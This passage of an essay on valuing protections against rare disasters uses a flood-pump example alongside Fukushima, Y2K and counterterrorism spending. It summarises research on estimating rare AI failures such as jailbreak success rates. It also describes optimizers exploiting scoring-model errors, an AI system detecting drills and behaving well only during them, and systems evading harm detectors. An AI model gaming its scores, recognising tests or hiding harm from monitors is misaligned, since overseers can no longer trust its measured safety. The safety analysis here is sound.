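Inspectors sometimes rely on outcomes too, as OSHA did with injury rates before the Texas City explosion. If inspections follow accidents, the penalty again depends on outcomes. *Best practices for implementing biosafety inspections in a clinical laboratory* estimates how this affects laboratory workers' intentions to follow safety guidelines. The estimated chance of compliance was 26% under its ordinary inspection scheme, 18% when inspections took place only after an incident, and 51% when violators received retraining.

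Censoring by protection also affects successful inspectors. If the threat of a penalty keeps every generator working, inspectors find nothing year after year, and a government that judges them by the violations they find will cut their budget. Signs of this problem include visits that become rarer after clean years or cluster after accidents. The owner can avoid it by testing the inspectors. Someone disables a generator at one network without telling the inspectors, keeps a spare connected, and records whether they report the fault. Repeating the test gives an estimate of *s*, which the owner also needs to set the penalty.

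### When the list is wrong

The owner has to know the right precautions before the disaster. A network can pass every inspection of its generators and still flood because debris has blocked the pumps' intakes. Inspectors won't notice that the list omits clearing the intakes, because they check only what is on it. The omission shows up in the log of near misses as stoppages that no listed precaution would have prevented. If compliance reaches 100% and the pumps still stop as often as before, the owner should look for a missing item before raising the penalty. A useless precaution costs money every year and is harder to spot, because it passes every inspection. To find it, the owner has to ask which disaster each item would prevent and how likely that disaster is, which the inspection records don't show.

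## Score against a model of the disaster

An inspector can check that the generators start, but somebody still has to judge whether they are worth $1 million a year. *Model-based evaluation* makes that judgement part of the score. Each year the owner uses a model to estimate the chance of a flood with the network as it stands, and scores the system on

surplus before flood losses − (modelled chance of a flood × loss)

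The amount subtracted is an *expected-loss charge*. It is $5 million a year without generators and zero with them, so a manager who cuts the generators saves $1 million and is charged $5 million in the same year. The charge has to replace the actual loss. If the owner subtracted both, each flood would count twice on average, and a manager would pay up to $10 million a year for generators worth $5 million.

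With the charge, the manager who cut the generators finishes ten years $40 million behind the one who kept them, whether or not there is a flood. An AI system in training gets the same signal in every simulated year. Like an inspection penalty, the charge is below a $10 million clip, and a company worth $50 million may well be able to pay it. An insurance premium has the same effect if the insurer lowers it for companies that keep generators.

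Unlike a checklist, the charge also lets the optimizer compare precautions. Suppose a smaller set of generators costs $300,000 a year and would limit the damage in a long blackout to $100 million. Adding its charge of $500,000 brings the total to $800,000 a year, which is $200,000 less than the total for the full set. An inspector whose checklist required the full set would penalize the better choice.

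### How wrong the model can be

The owner doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk. Keeping the generators is right at any yearly risk above the break-even probability of 1 in 1,000, and the true risk is 1 in 200. If a model understated the risk by a factor of four, the charge would still be $1.25 million, enough for the optimizer to keep the generators. If it understated the risk by a factor of ten, the charge would be $500,000, and the optimizer would cut them.

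Errors in the loss matter as much as errors in the probability, because the charge is the product of the two. Two errors that don't look serious alone can therefore make the charge much too low. If the model halves both, the charge is $1.25 million. If it puts the probability at a third of its true value and the loss at half, the charge is $833,000.

The tolerance for error shrinks as protection gets more expensive. If the generators cost $4 million a year, a model that understated the expected loss by slightly more than a fifth would lead the optimizer to cut them. Overstating the risk would keep the generators but waste money elsewhere. With a model that put the risk at twice its true level, the owner would pay $8 million a year to prevent an expected loss of $5 million.

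### Simulate the rare years more often

Suppose an engineer estimates the chance of a flood by running a simulator of the grid and the pumps for *n* years and counting floods. If the true chance is *p*, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is

√((1 − *p*)/(*np*))

To estimate a *p* of 1 in 200 with a relative error of 10%, the engineer needs 19,900 simulated years. Nearly all of those years have no disaster and add almost nothing to what the engineer knows.

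The remedy for clipped losses, simulating blackouts more often and counting each one for less, also avoids this waste. Statisticians call it *importance sampling*. If half of the simulated years have a long blackout, each flood counts as one hundredth of a flood. If *q* is the share of years with a blackout, the relative error becomes

√((1/*q* − 1)/*n*)

With *q* at one half this is 1/√*n*, and 100 simulated years are enough.

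The example makes the method look more useful than it is, because the engineer had to know the 1 in 200 figure to set the weight. In practice an engineer knows roughly how often the causes occur and wants to find out what follows from them. Suppose the network has generators, but they fail to start in one out of ten long blackouts, and the engineer doesn't know this. The chance of a flood is then 1 in 2,000 a year. Plain sampling would need 199,900 simulated years to estimate it to within 10%, while importance sampling with a blackout in half the simulated years would need 1,900.

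Importance sampling reduces the number of years that must be simulated, but it can't correct a wrong blackout rate in the simulator. If the simulator is set to one long blackout every 200 years and the true rate is one every 50, the estimate will be a quarter of what it should be, however long the simulation runs.

### Finding an AI system's rare failures

An engineer can measure how often an AI system itself fails by running it, and the main obstacle is the number of runs needed. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid that fell so rarely that random testing took more simulation than training. To find its falls faster, they trained a second network to predict which starting positions were dangerous. The finished agent fell too rarely to supply examples, so the second network learned from earlier versions of the agent, which had fallen much more often.

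They then drew starting positions in proportion to their natural frequency times the square root of the predicted danger, and reweighted the results. They also used the predictor simply to search for a failure, in the humanoid task and in a simulated driving task:

| Goal | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one fall (humanoid) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Find one crash (driving) | 1,000 | 5 |
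| Estimate the rate of falls to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Estimate the rate of crashes to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |

The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimates had to be that accurate 95% of the time. Estimating a rate takes far more episodes than finding one failure, because the tester has to cover all the ways of failing. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so a tester would have had to choose among those at random. The version chosen by testing with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as a typical random choice from the 36.

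This depends on the earlier versions' failures being related to the final version's. A simpler method reran the starting positions that had caused falls during training. It usually beat random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid, which had learned to handle those positions and still fell from others. A list of past accidents can mislead the owner of the pumps in the same way.

Jones and colleagues forecast failures they had not yet seen. They asked language models many differently worded questions about making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely each question was to draw out a harmful answer. For most forecasts, they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without waiting for the model to write it.

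The worst question in a large set is more dangerous than the worst in a small one. They found that each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the logarithm of the worst question's success probability shrinks toward zero by roughly the same ratio. Suppose the worst of 100 questions succeeds 1 time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1 time in 10,000. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, a ratio of two thirds, so the worst of 10,000 questions should succeed about 1 time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 time in 60.

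Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten most dangerous questions in each small set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of misuse cases. Across all their tests of the worst question, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% of all the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is good for an extrapolation of this size, but the owner would lose the generators if the charge were ten times too low. The forecasts also depend on the public asking the same kinds of questions as the testers did, and people trying to misuse a model will change their questions when the first ones fail.

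Two papers from 2026 apply importance sampling to language models' answers. A model draws each answer partly at random, so a question it has refused once may get a harmful answer on a later attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models. On the usual test, which takes only a model's most likely answer to each question, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 attempts at each question, Llama had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once and Qwen 63.9%.

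To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations so that it refused less often. They sampled from this altered version and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the results of plain sampling. They could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful one 95% of the time.

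The wording of a question greatly affected the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each question 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. The worst rewording of one question, about spreading xenophobia, raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one question is therefore a poor guide to the risk in public use. Estimates for 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst risks among the other 70%, but both sets came from the same source. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and it was tested only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

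Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. Plain sampling would take about 100 billion runs to estimate a probability that small to within 10%. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while penalizing it for drifting too far from the original, and then reweighted its outputs. The events were mostly harmless, such as a particular word or word fragment appearing in a short text, because the researchers needed events whose true probability they could calculate another way.

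After training, 128 samples were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the truth, on average over the rarest events tested on GPT-2 Small. An estimate this rough can be enough for a decision. If a failure costs $1 billion and happens once in a billion runs, the expected loss is $1 a run, and an estimate might put it anywhere from 7 cents to $15. A safeguard that costs 1 cent a run is worth buying anywhere in that range, but deciding whether to buy one that costs 50 cents requires a better estimate.

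For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method reduced computing by an average factor of more than 800 compared with plain sampling, including the computing used to train the copy. But for one common event, seen in about 1 in 400 texts, it used about 60 times as much computing as plain sampling. Both models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown the same accuracy on a large AI agent at work.

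### The path that the sampler misses

A simulation that rarely samples one cause of a disaster can produce a risk estimate that is too low but looks very precise. Suppose the yearly flood risk is 1 in 200, made up of 1 in 250 from winter storms and 1 in 1,000 from attacks on the grid's computers. The engineer sets the simulator to produce a storm blackout in half of the simulated years, but an attack in only 1 of every 100,000.

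In 999 out of 1,000 runs of 100 simulated years each, no attack occurs. The engineer reports a risk of about 1 in 250, and these runs agree well with one another. In the remaining run, an attack occurs. Because the simulator draws attacks 100 times too rarely, the resulting flood counts as 100 floods, and the estimated risk jumps above 100%. The average over all 1,000 runs is correct, so the estimator is unbiased, but an engineer who does only one run will almost certainly miss a fifth of the risk.

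Yang and colleagues warn that the usual check on importance sampling, which looks at how unequal the weights are, can give a good result even when the sample contains no example of one path to the disaster. They therefore recommend searching with a broad signal. For example, to estimate how often an AI agent gains extra permissions and deletes important data, a tester could push the agent towards issuing delete commands of any kind. Many of those runs would be harmless and waste some computing, but a narrower search might miss a whole way of failing.

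### Estimating a risk without a failing example

All of these methods need a failure that appears in some sample, or at least one that somebody can describe word for word. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has tried to avoid this requirement. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating the probability of failure from the network's structure. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if 20 internal features are active together, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of this is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to detect by sampling.

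If each of two generators fails to start 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if half of each generator's failures come from bad fuel in a shared tank, both fail about 1 time in 200, so an engineer who assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of 50.

Neural networks have many such shared causes. One method in the post uses the spread of values at each layer to predict the next layer. In the post's example of how this can fail, one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks that the answers match. They always match, but a method that doesn't track how the first answer was computed treats them as two independent coin flips and predicts a match half of the time.

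The Alignment Research Center reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments, so an owner can't rely on them now. The center hopes that even an estimate that is off by a large factor could distinguish a system that deliberately causes harm from one that could only do so by accident, because the deliberate system should cause harm far more often.

### Putting harm into the reward

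Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a counterfactual directly into what the system learns from. They compare each action with a reference action and define the harm rate as the chance that the action turns out worse. The system then maximizes

outcome − β × harm rate

where β sets how much the designer cares about harm. On data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, training on the outcome alone gave an average outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With β at 5, the harm rate fell to 8.1% and the outcome to 5.112. The patients as a group gave up about a sixth of the benefit so that far fewer would do worse than on the reference treatment.

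With keeping the generators as the reference, the harm rate for the pumps would be the share of years in which cutting the generators turns out badly. That share is 1 in 200, whether the flood costs $10 million or $1 billion. If the outcome is the surplus in a record without floods, the owner would have to set β above $200 million to keep the generators, and would need to know the size of the loss to choose that figure. Li and colleagues also define a harm value, which is the average of how much worse the action turns out than the reference. For cutting the generators, it is almost exactly $5 million a year, so penalizing it would reproduce the expected-loss charge.

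The harm rate has to be estimated with a model, because nobody can observe the same patient on two treatments at once. Li and colleagues use a formula that assumes bell-shaped outcomes and requires the designer to guess how closely a patient's results under the two treatments would be related. They recommend trying several guesses, since the data can't be used to tell which is right. With β at 5, the harm rate ranged from 8.1% to 11.3% across the three guesses they tried.

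Floods are a much worse fit for a bell curve. If the designer gave the formula the true averages and spread for the pumping network, it would put the harm rate of cutting the generators at 52%, about 100 times too high. If the designer estimated those figures from a quiet record instead, the formula would put the rate at practically zero. A method that works for frequent, moderate harms can therefore fail badly on rare, enormous ones, even though the definition of harm is sound.

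### Hurricane models before and after Andrew

Until the early 1990s, most American property insurers judged hurricane risk largely from their own past claims. Few severe hurricanes had struck Florida in the previous two decades, and builders had put up many houses along its coast in that time, so past claims understated the losses a severe hurricane could now cause. A 1986 industry study of extreme losses had examined how insurers would cope with two hurricanes costing $7 billion each.

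Applied Insurance Research, a small company founded by Karen Clark, sold a different kind of estimate. Clark had developed a *catastrophe model*, which simulates thousands of years of storms, calculates the wind at each insured building, and uses engineering data to estimate the damage. This splits a rare event into parts that have better records. Few storms hit any one town, but meteorologists have tracked hundreds across the Atlantic, and engineers can study how roofs fail in weaker winds.

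Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on August 24, 1992. Within hours, a catastrophe-modeling company told its clients that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, which many insurers found hard to believe. The final figure was about $15.5 billion, and several insurers failed. Catastrophe models then became standard, and insurers used them to set prices and decide how much cover to buy from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Reinsurance premiums are a commercial example of an expected-loss charge, which insurers now pay even in years without hurricanes.

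Hurricane Andrew gave good evidence that the model could estimate the damage once a particular storm had arrived, but much less evidence about how often such storms come, which matters just as much for the premium. An insurer who used the right damage and a frequency five times too low would have forecast Andrew's losses equally well and still have charged a fifth of the right premium.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

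The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan also had standby generators, and they would have passed an inspector's test on the morning of March 11, 2011. When an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid that day, they started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of them, including several in basements. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

The plant's original licence was based on a tsunami of about 3 metres. Its owner, TEPCO, later raised the estimate to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. The reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and the water reached about 14 or 15 metres. The estimates relied mainly on tsunamis recorded along that coast in the previous few centuries, so they were a more sophisticated way of inferring safety from the absence of past disasters.

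A different model had been available since 2002, when a government panel concluded that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including stretches where none was known to have started. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this conclusion to estimate that a tsunami could reach a height of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method further and built no new defences in the meantime. The company reported the estimate to its regulator four days before the disaster.

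TEPCO had some reason to doubt the panel's forecast. Experts disagreed about it, and in 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of negligence partly because it wasn't convinced that the forecast was reliable. The engineers' figure was close to the truth partly by luck, since the earthquake was much larger than the one they had modelled. But a disputed forecast still deserves some weight, and the company in effect gave the higher wave none by designing for a single height while the experts argued.

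The owner of the pumps can avoid this by averaging the risk estimates. Suppose one engineer puts the yearly risk of a long blackout at 1 in 100 and another thinks a long blackout is impossible. If the owner gives the first engineer more than a 10% chance of being right, the average is above the break-even probability of 1 in 1,000, and the owner should keep the generators even though the engineers still disagree.

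### When the optimizer finds the error

A model accurate enough for an ordinary decision may not be accurate enough for an optimizer to train against. Suppose there are 50 cheap substitutes for the generators, such as a software patch or a contract with a distant power station, and none would work in a long blackout. The model gets 95% of such cases right and treats the other 5% as full protection. An owner who tested the model on one substitute chosen at random would probably be satisfied.

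An optimizer that tries all 50 has a 92% chance of finding at least one that the model wrongly approves. It will then cut the generators, buy the substitute and report a charge of zero. A search for the highest score finds the model's mistakes as readily as real savings, so this can happen without any intent to deceive. The wider the search, the less the owner can infer about the selected plan from the model's average accuracy.

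A second model helps most if the optimizer has no access to it. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will wrongly approve the chosen substitute only 5% of the time. If the owner puts both models into the score, the optimizer can search for a substitute that passes both by mistake, and has a 12% chance of finding one among the 50. Rejecting a plan and letting the system try again has the same effect after enough attempts. Two models that rely on the same map of the grid may share mistakes, and then the second adds little. A drill that actually disconnects the grid tests the generators without relying on either model.

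The owner can also withhold credit for anything new until an engineer has tested it. This will delay some good ideas, but keeping the generators in the meantime costs only $1 million a year. If the modelled risk falls sharply soon after the optimizer makes a change, and the hidden model shows no improvement, the optimizer has probably found an error in the scoring model.

With AI systems, this approach can fail because the part that should recognize a catastrophe misses it. Angell and colleagues used other AI models to judge which answers were harmful, and note that a capable enough system might produce harm those models can't detect. The Alignment Research Center's proposal has the same weakness. A detector that catches a certain kind of harmful action only 1 time in 1,000 would still make a dangerous system's estimated risk higher than a safe one's. But if it never catches that kind of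 action, and the dangerous system has learned this, that system will look identical to the safe one.

### Pressure on the number

People can also change the model. Suppose a manager persuades the modellers to lower the yearly risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000. The charge for doing without generators falls from $5 million to $500,000, and cutting the generators now improves the score by $500,000 a year. A network that has already cut its generators gains $4.5 million a year from the new estimate alone. The modellers may not notice the pressure, because there is nearly always a respectable argument for a lower figure.

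The people who set the figure should therefore not be paid out of the surplus, and the owner should keep a dated record of every revision and the reason for it. In 1995 Florida set up a commission of experts to review hurricane models that insurers wanted to use to justify their prices. Pressure on those models can go both ways, since insurers may want a high estimate to support higher premiums and homeowners may want a low one. In the pumping network, nearly all the pressure is to lower the estimate. Revisions that almost always lower the estimated risk, or several estimates just below 1 in 1,000, are good reasons to ask for an independent review.

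People will seldom be able to settle a dispute about the final estimate from the record, because ten years without a long blackout are almost as likely at an annual risk of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 200. This makes exaggerated estimates hard to disprove, as well as low ones. A consultant who sells generators could claim an annual risk of 1 in 50, and even if that were correct, the district would have an 82% chance of getting through a decade without a long blackout.

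The parts of the model are easier to test. Suppose it predicts four short blackouts in a decade and gives each a 1.25% chance of becoming a long one, so that the chance of a long blackout is about 1 in 200 a year. If the grid operator's log shows twelve short blackouts over a decade, the estimate of four is almost certainly too low, and the owner can correct it without waiting for a flood. A grid that averaged four would have twelve or more in fewer than 1 decade in 1,000.

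Testing the 1.25% is harder. An engineer would need to observe about 240 short blackouts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one turn into a long one, and the pumping network would take 600 years to have that many. Sixty separate grids could provide them in a decade, if the engineer can show that those grids fail in the same way as this one.

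## Decide which protections to keep

A decade without a flood is likely whether or not the generators are needed, and whether or not they would work. Ten dry years therefore don't prove a manager's claim that the generators are unnecessary or a consultant's claim that they are working. An owner who accepted the consultant's reasoning could use it to justify any spending, even on equipment that would fail in a blackout.

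Some officials have an incentive to overspend on protection. Suppose a safety officer would lose her job after a flood but doesn't have to fund the generators. A second set would cost another $1 million a year and help only when the first set failed to start. If that happens in one long blackout in ten, the second set saves an expected $500,000 a year. The officer will ask for it anyway, but the owner should refuse because it costs twice what it is expected to save.

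### The cost of homeland security

*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) argues that the United States overspent in this way after the September 11 attacks. It quotes the journalist James Fallows, who observed that a politician who supports more counterterrorism "can never be proven wrong". The politician can say that the measures worked if no attack comes, and that the country needs more of them if one does.

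By their count, the extra cost over the following decade was more than $1 trillion, including indirect costs such as time lost at airports. Their main calculation uses only the extra government spending, $75 billion a year, and estimates its benefit as

attacks per year without it × loss per attack × share of the loss it prevents

They assume that older measures and a more watchful public prevent 50% of the loss, and that the new spending prevents another 45%. They chose these figures to favour the spending and did not measure them. If a typical attack costs $100 million, the spending breaks even only if 1,667 attacks a year would otherwise occur and it stops 750 of them.

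Defenders of the spending can reply that attacks are rare because it works. This would be censoring by protection, and it could be true. But protection that prevents 95% of attacks lets 5% through, and those would be on record. Multiplying each break-even figure by 5% shows how many to expect:

| Loss per attack | Attacks needed to break even | Attacks that would still get through |
|---|---|---|
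| $100 million | 1,667 a year | 83 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year | 8 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year | 5 every 3 years |
| $200 billion (September 11) | 5 every 6 years | 1 in 24 years |
| $5 trillion (nuclear bomb in New York) | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 600 years |

In *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, Mueller and Stewart count 124 plots by Islamist extremists in the United States from September 2001 through 2017. The authorities stopped 97 of them, and the plotters carried out the other 27 in some form, killing someone in ten cases. These numbers are far too low for small attacks to justify counterterrorism spending. For attacks on the scale of September 11, however, there would be about a 51% chance of seeing none in 16 years even if the spending exactly broke even. The record therefore can't show whether preventing the largest attacks justifies the spending.

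Mueller and Stewart point out that most of the plotters were incompetent, and they estimate that without the arrests, deaths might have risen from six a year to 12 or 18. Officials often mention secret successes, but a Washington Post reporter who asked for examples received none. Mueller and Stewart accept that security has probably steered terrorists away from military bases and aircraft, though they think a determined attacker could easily find another target. Anderson (2008), in *The Assumptions Behind the Assumptions in the War on Terror*, notes that it is hard to show why an event did not happen, which is a difficulty for both sides.

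### Can rare, enormous attacks justify it?

Critics also object to the use of averages. *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism* (Anderson, 2017) endorses the argument that terrorism has a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which a few huge events matter most and even 50 years of data may not predict the next year. Mueller and Stewart answer that tornado deaths also vary widely, by up to twentyfold from year to year. This answer is weak because the September 11 attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest attack.

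Estimating the tail gives a better answer. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), Clauset and Woodard took 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, removed September 11, and fitted several curves to the larger attacks that remained. They repeated this on many random resamples of the data. They estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as large as September 11 in those 40 years. A 35% chance corresponds to about one such attack every 93 years.

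One of their curves is a power law, in which the chance that an attack exceeds a given size is proportional to that size raised to the power of −1.4. Under this curve, attacks at least as deadly as September 11 would kill 3.5 times as many people as September 11 did, on average. If costs rose in proportion, the average attack of this kind would cost $700 billion, and such attacks would cost the world an average of $7.5 billion a year. Preventing 45% of that is worth $3.4 billion a year, so the $75 billion would still be about 22 times what the prevention is worth.

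The calculation is limited because the attacks took place in a world that already had some protection, and a curve fitted to bombings and shootings may not apply to a nuclear weapon. Preventing a nuclear attack on New York could justify the spending if one would otherwise happen once in 30 years. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears such an attack should pay to prevent nuclear terrorism specifically.

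They also treat two failed nuclear forecasts as refuted, but the evidence against the first is stronger. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the risk of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. If he was right, eleven years without an explosion had only a 9% chance. The political scientist Graham Allison thought a nuclear terrorist attack on America more likely than not within a decade. If he meant 51%, a decade without an attack had a 49% chance.

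In an earlier article, Anderson objects on moral grounds that people treat deliberate killing as worse than an accident. An official in charge of public money could accept this and count each death from terrorism twice, as a study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested, but that would not close a 22-to-1 gap between cost and benefit. Anderson also argues that money saved on security counts as available for vaccines or road safety only if somebody would spend it there. This weakens the comparison with other ways of saving lives, but spending $75 billion to get $3.4 billion of protection is a bad purchase no matter how the savings would be used.

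The verdict on total counterterrorism spending doesn't apply to every measure it funds. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, calculate that the FBI's $3 billion a year for counterterrorism would pay for itself if it prevented 90% of the damage from one attack as destructive as September 11 every 60 years. Strengthened cockpit doors also seem worth their cost. Mueller and Stewart judge that air marshals and body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work and reduce the risk very little.

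Suppose the pumping network has ten protections that each cost $1 million a year. The generators save $5 million a year and the other nine save $200,000 each, so together they cost $10 million and save $6.8 million. Cutting all ten would leave the district $3.2 million a year better off, but keeping the generators and cutting the rest would raise that to $7.2 million.

### The year-2000 repairs

Britain, Canada and Australia spent proportionately less than half as much on homeland security as the United States, according to Mueller and Stewart. People on one side of the dispute over the year-2000 computer problem make the same kind of comparison. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion preventing this, and worldwide estimates ran to several hundred billion dollars. Very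 little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people still disagree about why.

Sceptics, including the economist John Quiggin, point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent comparatively little and that an estimated 1.5 million small American businesses did nothing. None of them suffered the widespread failures that some forecasters had predicted.

Defenders answer that many of these countries and firms depended less on computers, or used software that its makers had already repaired for other customers. Suppose fifty pumping networks run the same control program, and one of them pays $10 million to find and fix a fault that would have cost each network $1 million. The other 49 get the repair free and have no failures, so comparing them with the network that paid makes the $10 million look wasted, even though it prevented $50 million in losses.

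Some faults also got through. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women until May 2000, and 154 women received the wrong estimate of their risk of a Down's syndrome pregnancy.

The comparison is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, such as the collapse of power grids in unprepared countries. It is much weaker evidence about large banks, since nearly all of them made the repairs. It also doesn't show which repairs were worth making. A shopkeeper could fix a till after it failed, but waiting for a failure was too risky for the operator of a payment network.

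Engineers could test more directly by setting the clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in Michigan in the late 1990s, the security system shut down and nobody could get out. A company could have counted the failures its repairs prevented by running an unrepaired copy of each program alongside the repaired one into January 2000.

### Cut the power on purpose

The owner of the pumps can also reveal the generators' benefit by cutting the mains power on a random day each year and scoring whether the pumps keep running. A network without generators fails this test every time, so the owner sees a difference every year that would otherwise appear about once in 200 years.

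One drill per calendar year leaves a loophole, because a manager who passes in March can do without generators until January. On average, this would save half the generators' yearly cost. The owner can close the loophole by giving every day a 1 in 365 chance of a drill, including the day after a drill. This would still average one drill a year, though 37% of years would have none. A charge of more than $1 million for each failure would then make the generators worth keeping for an optimizer that maximizes its average score.

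A drill tests whether the pumps would run if the mains failed, but not how often the mains fail, so a well-maintained defence against an impossible event would pass every drill. Drills should also last as long as the blackouts they represent, because a generator that runs for an hour may still overheat or run out of fuel on the second day.

Staff can learn to pass a drill by filling the tanks when they hear that one is coming. Fuel purchases that cluster just before drills are a sign of this, and the owner should then tell fewer people the date.

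The drill can be dangerous. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until standby generators took over. Operators had disabled several safety systems beforehand. The owner should keep the mains ready to reconnect, stop the drill at a set water level and postpone it if heavy rain is due. Because of that postponement, no drill will show how the generators perform in a storm.

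### Break the software, stress the bank

Software engineers use a similar method called *fault injection*, deliberately causing failures to see whether a system copes. Since about 2010, Netflix has used a program called Chaos Monkey to randomly shut down servers it rents from Amazon, during working hours so that engineers can respond. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of its servers for an urgent security repair. Netflix reported that 218 of its roughly 2,700 database servers were restarted and 22 of those did not come back, but its customers lost no service.

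Fault injection tests whether a system survives the faults that engineers introduce, so it misses the ones they haven't thought of. Shutting down one server at a time also shows little about a fault that affects all the servers at once. Teams may prepare for the usual fault and neglect others, so engineers need to vary the faults they inject.

A system may recognise the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce their pollution only during them. An AI system running the pumps could similarly learn that an engineer logging in at the substation means a drill, and keep the generators ready only at those times. The owner can guard against this by opening the same switch that a real failure would open, and by comparing how the generators perform in drills and in short, real blackouts.

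Bank supervisors calculate the effects of a financial crisis because they can't cause one to test the banks. In a *stress test*, they describe a severe recession, estimate each bank's losses and check whether the bank would have enough capital left. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion.

A stress test measures how a bank would do in one imagined crisis, if the model of its losses is right. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test in July 2010, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed in July 2011 and collapsed that October when it could no longer borrow, a risk the test did not measure.

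Banks can pass a stress test by raising their capital just before supervisors measure it and lowering it afterwards. Supervisors can make this harder by keeping the measurement date secret. If banks know the model, they can also move into loans whose risk it underestimates, so supervisors should withhold some scenarios.

### A procedure for keeping and cutting

The owner should take these steps in order, because a floor under a useless protection only makes the waste permanent.

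1. *Estimate the break-even probability.* Divide the yearly cost by the loss that the protection would actually prevent. If the generators start nine times out of ten, they prevent $900 million of a $1 billion loss, and the break-even probability is 1 in 900. Do this for each protection separately, and multiply likelihood by loss. Mueller and Stewart describe a government scale that instead added up to 20 points for likelihood to up to 80 for vulnerability and consequences, so a target that nobody would attack could still score 80.

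2. *Test that the protection works.* In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted a live database, and the company discovered that none of its five backup methods was working properly. A copy that someone happened to have made six hours earlier saved most of the data. If the pumps stop in a drill, repair the generators before debating how likely a blackout is.

3. *Set a floor that the optimizer may not lower.* A floor is a minimum level of protection that nobody can trade for a higher score. For the network it could be that the pumps must run for three days without mains power. The AI system can look for a cheaper way to meet this requirement, but it should not have permission to cancel the generator contract before an engineer has tested the replacement.

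4. *Name who may change the floor, and on what evidence.* This should be someone whose pay does not depend on the surplus, such as an independent engineer. Write down in advance what would count, such as a new power line or a study of the grid. A statute did this job for the BRIC disaster grants, though enforcing it took a court.

5. *Judge a proposed cut by modelled risk, not by quiet years.* Suppose a second power line lowers the modelled risk of a long blackout from 1 in 200 to 1 in 5,000. The generators now save $200,000 a year, and the owner should let them go. If there is more than a 1 in 6 chance that both lines share a weakness and the risk is still 1 in 200, the average risk remains above 1 in 1,000 and the generators should stay.

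If a manager's only argument for a cut is ten years without a long blackout, the owner should reject it.

### What floors cost

If the second power line makes the generators unnecessary and nobody reviews the floor, the district wastes $800,000 a year. Twenty such floors would waste $16 million a year. Protection can also do harm that nobody records. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport security causes at least 500 extra road deaths a year, because delays lead some travellers to drive instead of fly. An owner should count such harm against the protection before setting a floor.

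Regular reviews reduce the waste. The floor should stay in force until a review changes it. If it expired automatically, a manager could remove the generators by delaying the review. The reviewer should also have to justify keeping a floor, because otherwise the safety officer's second set of generators could become permanent.

Floors can also be too rigid. The economist Charles Goodhart tells of a traveller who reaches a station late at night and finds one taxi, whose driver refuses to take him because the rules require a taxi to be waiting there at all times. Similarly, if the fuel tanks always had to be full, staff could not run the generators in a blackout. The owner should specify when staff may use the reserve and how soon they must replace it.

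Rules written after a disaster often protect only against a repeat of it. In December 2001 a man tried to detonate explosives in his shoes on an airliner, but passengers and crew stopped him. American airports made most passengers remove their shoes from 2006 until July 2025, although a terrorist could still have hidden a bomb elsewhere, as one did in his underwear in 2009.

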